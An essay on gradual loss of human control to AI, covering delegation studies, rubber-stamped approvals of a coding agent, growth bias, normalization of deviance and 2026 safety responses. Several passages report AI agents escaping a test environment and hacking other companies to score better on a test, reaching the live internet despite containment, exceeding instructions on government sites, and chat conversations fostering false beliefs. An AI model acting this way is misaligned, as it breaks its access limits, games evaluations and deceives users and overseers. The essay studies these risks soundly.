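In studies, people usually want the final say over tasks they give to AI. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues presented 289 American adults with tasks from nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health or professional work, and many wanted AI to do most of a task while they kept oversight or final authority. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants chose to check the AI's work in 59 percent of 392 trials, refused its help in 29 percent and delegated fully in 12 percent. Even when they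 trusted the AI highly, they kept control 79 percent of the time.

People seem to supervise AI more loosely at work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to act. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe, and the same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. But Anthropic concluded that many people were approving requests without reading them, and in August it made an automated check the default. Giving AI a job that people seemed to be doing badly is the kind of sensible small step that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users already let the agent run without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced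 users give it more freedom.

People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described checking AI less closely when the stakes seemed low or time was short, sometimes without noticing. One said that people who didn't use AI tools would fall behind those who did, which is the competitive pressure in Kulveit's second step. The checks people still make may also get worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced programmers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. This dependence is still reversible, because programmers can go back to reading the code.

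In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied how individuals could lose control of their own beliefs and choices when using AI. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, make moral judgments for them or script actions that conflict with their values. The most common severe risk was false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one moderate or severe risk.

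The problem seemed to grow in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people sending ratings may have changed. Users also rated the risky conversations higher than average. A company that trained its models to earn good ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour, much as the police in Christiano's example encourage silence. But the study covers individuals, and Sharma and colleagues describe Kulveit's scenario as more permanent and structural. They also don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where she wants if she has GPS.

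### How fast "gradual" would be

In this debate, "gradual" means slower than a takeover that takes days or weeks. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz warns that the process might not take many years. Some versions are slower, such as the one in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which imagines the world around 2049.

Forecasts of AI's abilities vary just as widely. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran that spring about a similar milestone, AI that outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median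 expert forecast was 2050, assuming the milestone is reached this century. A handover would take longer than the technology, because organisations need time to adopt it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already sees people allowing its models less independence than the models could handle.

If the share of important decisions made by people fell from 90 to 10 percent over ten years, it would shrink by about 20 percent a year, far above Rejeski's threshold of 2 to 3 percent. At a fertility rate of 1.4, births fall by only about 1.3 percent a year.

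Two of the usual explanations for neglecting slow harm would hardly apply to such a handover. There would be little generational amnesia, because after ten years nearly every adult would remember making the decisions. Discounting wouldn't justify much neglect either, since at 3 percent a year, a loss ten years away still counts for 74 percent of its full value. If the same handover took sixty years, the human share would shrink by 3.6 percent a year, and both explanations would apply.

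People can detect a faster trend sooner, but they have less time to respond to it. If a town needs decades of records to confirm a slow warming trend, it may still have time to act, whereas a ten-year handover to AI would be complete after two or three elections.

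## Whether gradual harm from AI gets too little attention

Voters could use those elections to slow or reverse a handover to AI, but only if they paid attention to it. The argument that they wouldn't pay attention has four premises.

1. Gradual harm from AI comes in small steps.
2. People soon treat each step as normal.
3. People respond little to what seems normal.
4. They need to respond before the harm is plain.

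Most of the evidence for these premises comes from studies of weather, fish and floods, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

### Small steps that soon seem normal

The first premise is true by definition, because a loss of influence counts as gradual disempowerment only if it comes through many small transfers. But small transfers can add up quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Letting Claude write one function is a small decision, but Claude took over most of the engineers' coding within a few years, and they almost certainly noticed. The premise may fit courts or town councils better, since they adopt new tools more slowly.

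The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from subjects other than AI. Twitter users stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years, and young fishermen take depleted stocks as normal. If people got used to AI at the same pace as the weather, they would have lost sight of little so far. With a lag of four years, someone in December 2026 would compare current AI with AI in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and would notice nearly all the change since. People may well get used to a useful tool faster than to unusual weather, but that needs to be measured.

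If people were getting used to AI, their worry should fall as it spreads. Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still 50 percent in 2025. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people willingly use AI for daily chores but still worry about its effects on society, including that it will erode basic human abilities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes growing nervousness about AI across more than 30 countries, although majorities in most of them expect more benefit than harm. These findings don't look like people getting used to AI. But AI keeps changing, so someone may have got used to chatbots and become newly alarmed by AI agents that act on their own.

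Comparing people who use AI with people who don't gives the premise more support. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans, which the polling company YouGov ran in November and December 2025. Of those who used AI at work every day, 54 percent worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of people who didn't use AI at all. Of the same daily users, 46 percent worried that people would become unable to think for themselves (cognitive dependency), compared with 62 percent of people who never used AI at work.

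The answers about dependency are the most interesting because dependency would build up gradually. Of the 56 percent of respondents who worried about it, only about a fifth would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of the 44 percent who didn't worry. So roughly a quarter of Americans would feel such disruption, and more than half of them are not worried about dependency.

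That could be because people stop worrying as they come to rely on AI. It could also be because people who like new technology use AI more and worry about it less, or because regular users have learned what AI can't do. Someone who would be lost without AI for a day might still think perfectly well for herself, just as people who would be lost without a telephone do. Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same people from before they start using AI until a few years afterwards.

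### What people worry about

Familiar dangers worried people most in the same survey, the opposite of what we should expect if the third premise is right. Job loss was the most common worry, at 64 percent, followed by cognitive dependency and then misinformation, at 52 percent. Anthropic points out that the most common fears all have precedents in earlier technology. More people worried about criminals and governments misusing AI than about AI "going rogue".

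These percentages include anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so they are a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Respondents could also flag as many of the 20 harms as they liked, without having to choose between them. Still, the percentages aren't evidence that the public overlooks gradual harm in general, since the second most common fear was of a slow loss that most of the people who feared it had not yet experienced.

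Concern about losing political influence is harder to find in these results. Someone may worry about losing her job without considering that a government that no longer taxes her wages may also listen to her less. People who worry about gradual disempowerment may therefore be worrying about only one part of it.

Some critics think talk of human extinction makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated possible outcomes of AI, such as biased decisions, misinformation and catastrophe.

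The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

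People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 could have given the same answer.

The experiments measured opinions straight after people had read the headlines, and participants could give every harm a high rating. But a legislature has limited time, so extinction could still displace other subjects there, as the pandemic displaced talk of climate change without much reducing concern about it. Hoes and Gilardi also did not set out to test gradual disempowerment, which is neither an immediate harm nor a sudden catastrophe and could get less attention than either.

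### Extending fast growth in a straight line

People might also neglect gradual harm from AI because they see the change so far but underestimate how fast it will continue. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) list this error, exponential growth bias, among the reasons warnings of extinction fail to mobilise the public. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period, but people tend to expect it to grow by closer to the same amount each time.

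The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated the bias in 1975. They showed people a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years and asked for its value five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Adding the last year's rise of 93 each year would give only 613. In their experiments, it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growth processes. Wagenaar and Han Timmers later found that a longer series of figures didn't help either.

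Later researchers found the same error where it could harm people. The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for correct answers about compound growth, and estimated in 2016 that about a third ignored compounding altogether. People with a stronger bias had saved less. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans thought the coronavirus was spreading roughly linearly. People gave higher estimates and became more willing to support social distancing when the researchers told them to avoid this mistake. So the error can affect what people want done, and correcting it is at least sometimes possible.

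Suppose AI makes 1 percent of a company's decisions in one year, 2 percent in the next and 4 percent in the third. A manager who assumes the share will keep rising by two points a year expects it to reach 12 percent four years later and to pass half after 24 years. If the share keeps doubling instead, it will reach 64 percent in four years. The manager remembers every past figure correctly, so better records would not help her, though they would help someone whose baseline had shifted.

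But by the eighth year the share would have to be 128 percent. All such growth slows eventually, and people who have learned to distrust linear forecasts can make the opposite mistake of expecting too much change. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 percent of those surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce the number of staff at their organisations, but only 14 percent reported a reduction a year later. In 2026, 39 percent expected one in the coming year.

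Growth bias also applies only to things with a natural unit, such as money, hours or jobs. Ability has no natural unit. A model's test score may rise in a straight line while the length of the tasks it can finish keeps doubling, and neither is the correct measure of its ability.

The best evidence on whether the bias applies to AI is *The AI expectations gap* (2026), for which Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked American adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. The two groups differed about the future of AI. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the samples were 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and the groups had similar views of what AI could do at the time, August 2026.

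| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39 percent agree | 91 percent agree |
| Share of own working time that AI could take over (average) | 28 percent | 75 percent |
| Growth of the US economy that their answers imply (median) | 5.4 percent | 17.1 percent |

The public agreed with the insiders about the present but expected less of the next four years. This fits growth bias, which would show up in expectations about the future, better than blindness to slow change, which should have left the public out of date about the present.

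This result has other possible explanations. Anthropic's staff may be too optimistic about their own product, and they do work that suits AI unusually well. Among people who used AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three-quarters. An office manager and a programmer could use the same reasoning and correctly expect different things for their own jobs. The public was also not strictly extending a straight line, because growth of 5.4 percent would be about twice the usual American rate.

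Even so, if people give too little weight to what AI will be able to do in the next few years, growth bias explains this better than blindness does. Shifting baselines may matter more for things that change over decades, such as how many people can run a tax office without AI.

### Normalization of deviance

The public has little say in how AI companies test their models. The people who do have a say watch the models closely, but close observers can get used to danger too. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

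Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber rings were supposed to seal the joint, and the design allowed no damage to them. From 1981, engineers inspecting used boosters sometimes found that gas had eroded the rings. They calculated that the rings would still hold and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with worse damage, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted instead of the original design. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to regard a departure from a safe standard as normal because no disaster has followed.

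In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers were not reckless and mostly followed NASA's own rules. Their mistake was partly statistical. If every launch had a 4 percent chance of disaster, 24 launches in a row would still succeed 38 percent of the time, so the 24 successful launches before the disaster were weak evidence of safety. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that the cold might stiffen the rings, but among the flights with damage, there seemed to be no clear link between damage and temperature. The commission that investigated the disaster later included the flights without damage, and found that all four flights with joints at 17 °C or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

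Some people now apply Vaughan's term to AI. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in 2025 that companies were trusting AI agents with more and more because attackers had not yet exploited them, and were mistaking luck for security. Showing that Vaughan's process was at work would require evidence of a safety standard, staff who saw that practice had departed from it, and a decision to accept the departure because nothing bad had happened.

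The evidence from AI companies so far does not show that people saw warnings and came to accept them. One example comes close: programmers approve nearly all of a coding agent's requests, often without reading them, so a safety check has become a formality. But nobody has shown that a run of harmless approvals caused this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring of its most advanced models did not cover every training run in which they could use tools. That is a gap in coverage, which is different from staff accepting a warning they had seen.

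NASA kept flying when the shuttle's O-rings did not perform as designed, but OpenAI's response to a failure in September looks more like the opposite of normalization. One of its agents, which was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, found a way onto the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

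Internal records could still change this assessment. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company was also reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching government websites had gone beyond their instructions. If staff knew about these at the time and classed them as acceptable, Vaughan's term would fit. It would also fit if pauses became routine and the conditions for ending them loosened, which outsiders will be able to check because OpenAI expects to pause again.

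### What prompted action in 2026

Several of the calls for caution about AI in 2026 came after forecasts rather than disasters. This suggests that people, unlike most news coverage, do not respond only to events.

| Date | Response | What prompted it | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic, then OpenAI, called for an international means of slowing AI development | A forecast that AI could soon build its own successors | AI advancing faster than safety work |
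| July | More than 200 economists and AI figures urged action | A forecast | Economic and social disruption |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" | A forecast, a week after OpenAI disclosed a serious breach | AI advancing beyond human control |
| July–August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The breach, and a forecast about its next model | Cyberattacks by AI |
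| 3 September | Sponsors of state AI laws issued a joint warning | The breach and similar incidents | AI agents going rogue |
| September | OpenAI paused training again | An agent reached the internet | Containment |

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score better on a test. Axios describes both the breach and the earlier disclosures as triggers for the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The letter's full text, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, does not mention the breach. The signatories wrote that leading companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

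The timing makes it hard to say how much the breach contributed. Gathering over a thousand signatures at rival companies in a week takes some preparation, but the breach may have persuaded people to sign. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI had made a similar proposal in June, which was weeks before it disclosed the breach.

Forecasts mostly led to statements, while incidents led people to stop work. OpenAI's August account is a partial exception, because the company attributed its two-week pause both to the breach and to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. It also said that its new monitoring takes extra computing power, about a fifth as much as the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that most of the company's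 safety framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were theoretical. OpenAI had written rules in advance, then, but strengthened them after something went wrong. Governments acted in much the same order to protect the ozone layer.

Hardly any of these responses dealt with a gradual loss of influence. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) said that the incidents, which involved hacking and deception, "should serve as a warning shot". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes containing models during research, monitoring them at work inside the company and guarding against misuse and misalignment after release. If a city replaced its planning department with a model that was honest, secure and good at planning, no alarm would go off, because everyone involved would have authorised the change.

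The employees' letter is vaguer. It says that society may need time to "address emerging risks", and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that this could mean anything from today's hacking to the end of humanity. It could also cover gradual disempowerment. Of the signatories whose reasons Mowshowitz quotes, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI came closest to that subject, arguing that democratic processes should set the pace of AI development. Others wrote about a runaway "intelligence explosion", misuse and international competition. Their reasons may not be typical, since only 70 of the 1,134 signatories listed in akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), made on the day of publication, left a public comment.

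Slower development might also help with gradual harm by giving institutions more time to adapt. But a pause in training doesn't stop companies from handing more work to the models they already have. OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It would not have stopped an office from replacing its clerks with existing models during that time.

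The economists' appeal in July was the clearest response to a gradual harm. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, also quotes Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for doubting that AI will raise productivity much, who thinks AI will likely displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. That is about 1 percent a year, well below the rate at which Rejeski thought people start to notice a trend. People noticed this one anyway, perhaps because everyone understands what losing a job means.

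### Whether a wary public would react in time

Many people who doubt the gradual scenario think the public neglects AI now because it has seen little direct evidence of danger, but will react once AI's power is obvious. Americans similarly paid little attention to airport security before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then accepted far more of it, arguably too much.

The public is wary of AI companies. In Anthropic's survey, 15 percent of Americans trusted them to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Seventy-one percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. The reaction may also grow, since most people still find AI only modestly useful, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). State legislators took only six weeks to respond to the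 July breach.

But wariness doesn't always become policy. Only 27 percent put slowing AI development for safety among their top three measures. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. Public anger may also focus on the most visible targets, such as data centres. Guggenheim writes that a moratorium on building them is going mainstream among House Democrats. A moratorium might slow AI down, but it would not settle which jobs or powers people should keep.

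The larger difficulty is that people may hand control to AI without any event like a hijacking. A manager who gets a report in a minute instead of a week feels more powerful, even if AI made nearly every choice in it. Many managers could each feel they had gained control while people as a whole were losing it.

The fourth premise is that even a strong reaction would have to come in time. Suppose a tax office hands 10 percent of its cases to AI each year and lets go of 10 percent of its original staff. To take the work back, it needs at least 30 percent of those staff to train new people. If taxpayers revolt in the fifth year, half the staff are still there and the office can recover. If they revolt in the ninth year, only a tenth are left and it can't, even though the taxpayers are just as angry and have much better evidence.

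The 30 percent is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for any institution. Where it is low, or where retired staff and good manuals can fill the gap, people can safely wait until the harm is plain. An office could find out by running without AI for a week each year, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. A failed test would also give the public a visible event to react to while there was still time to act.
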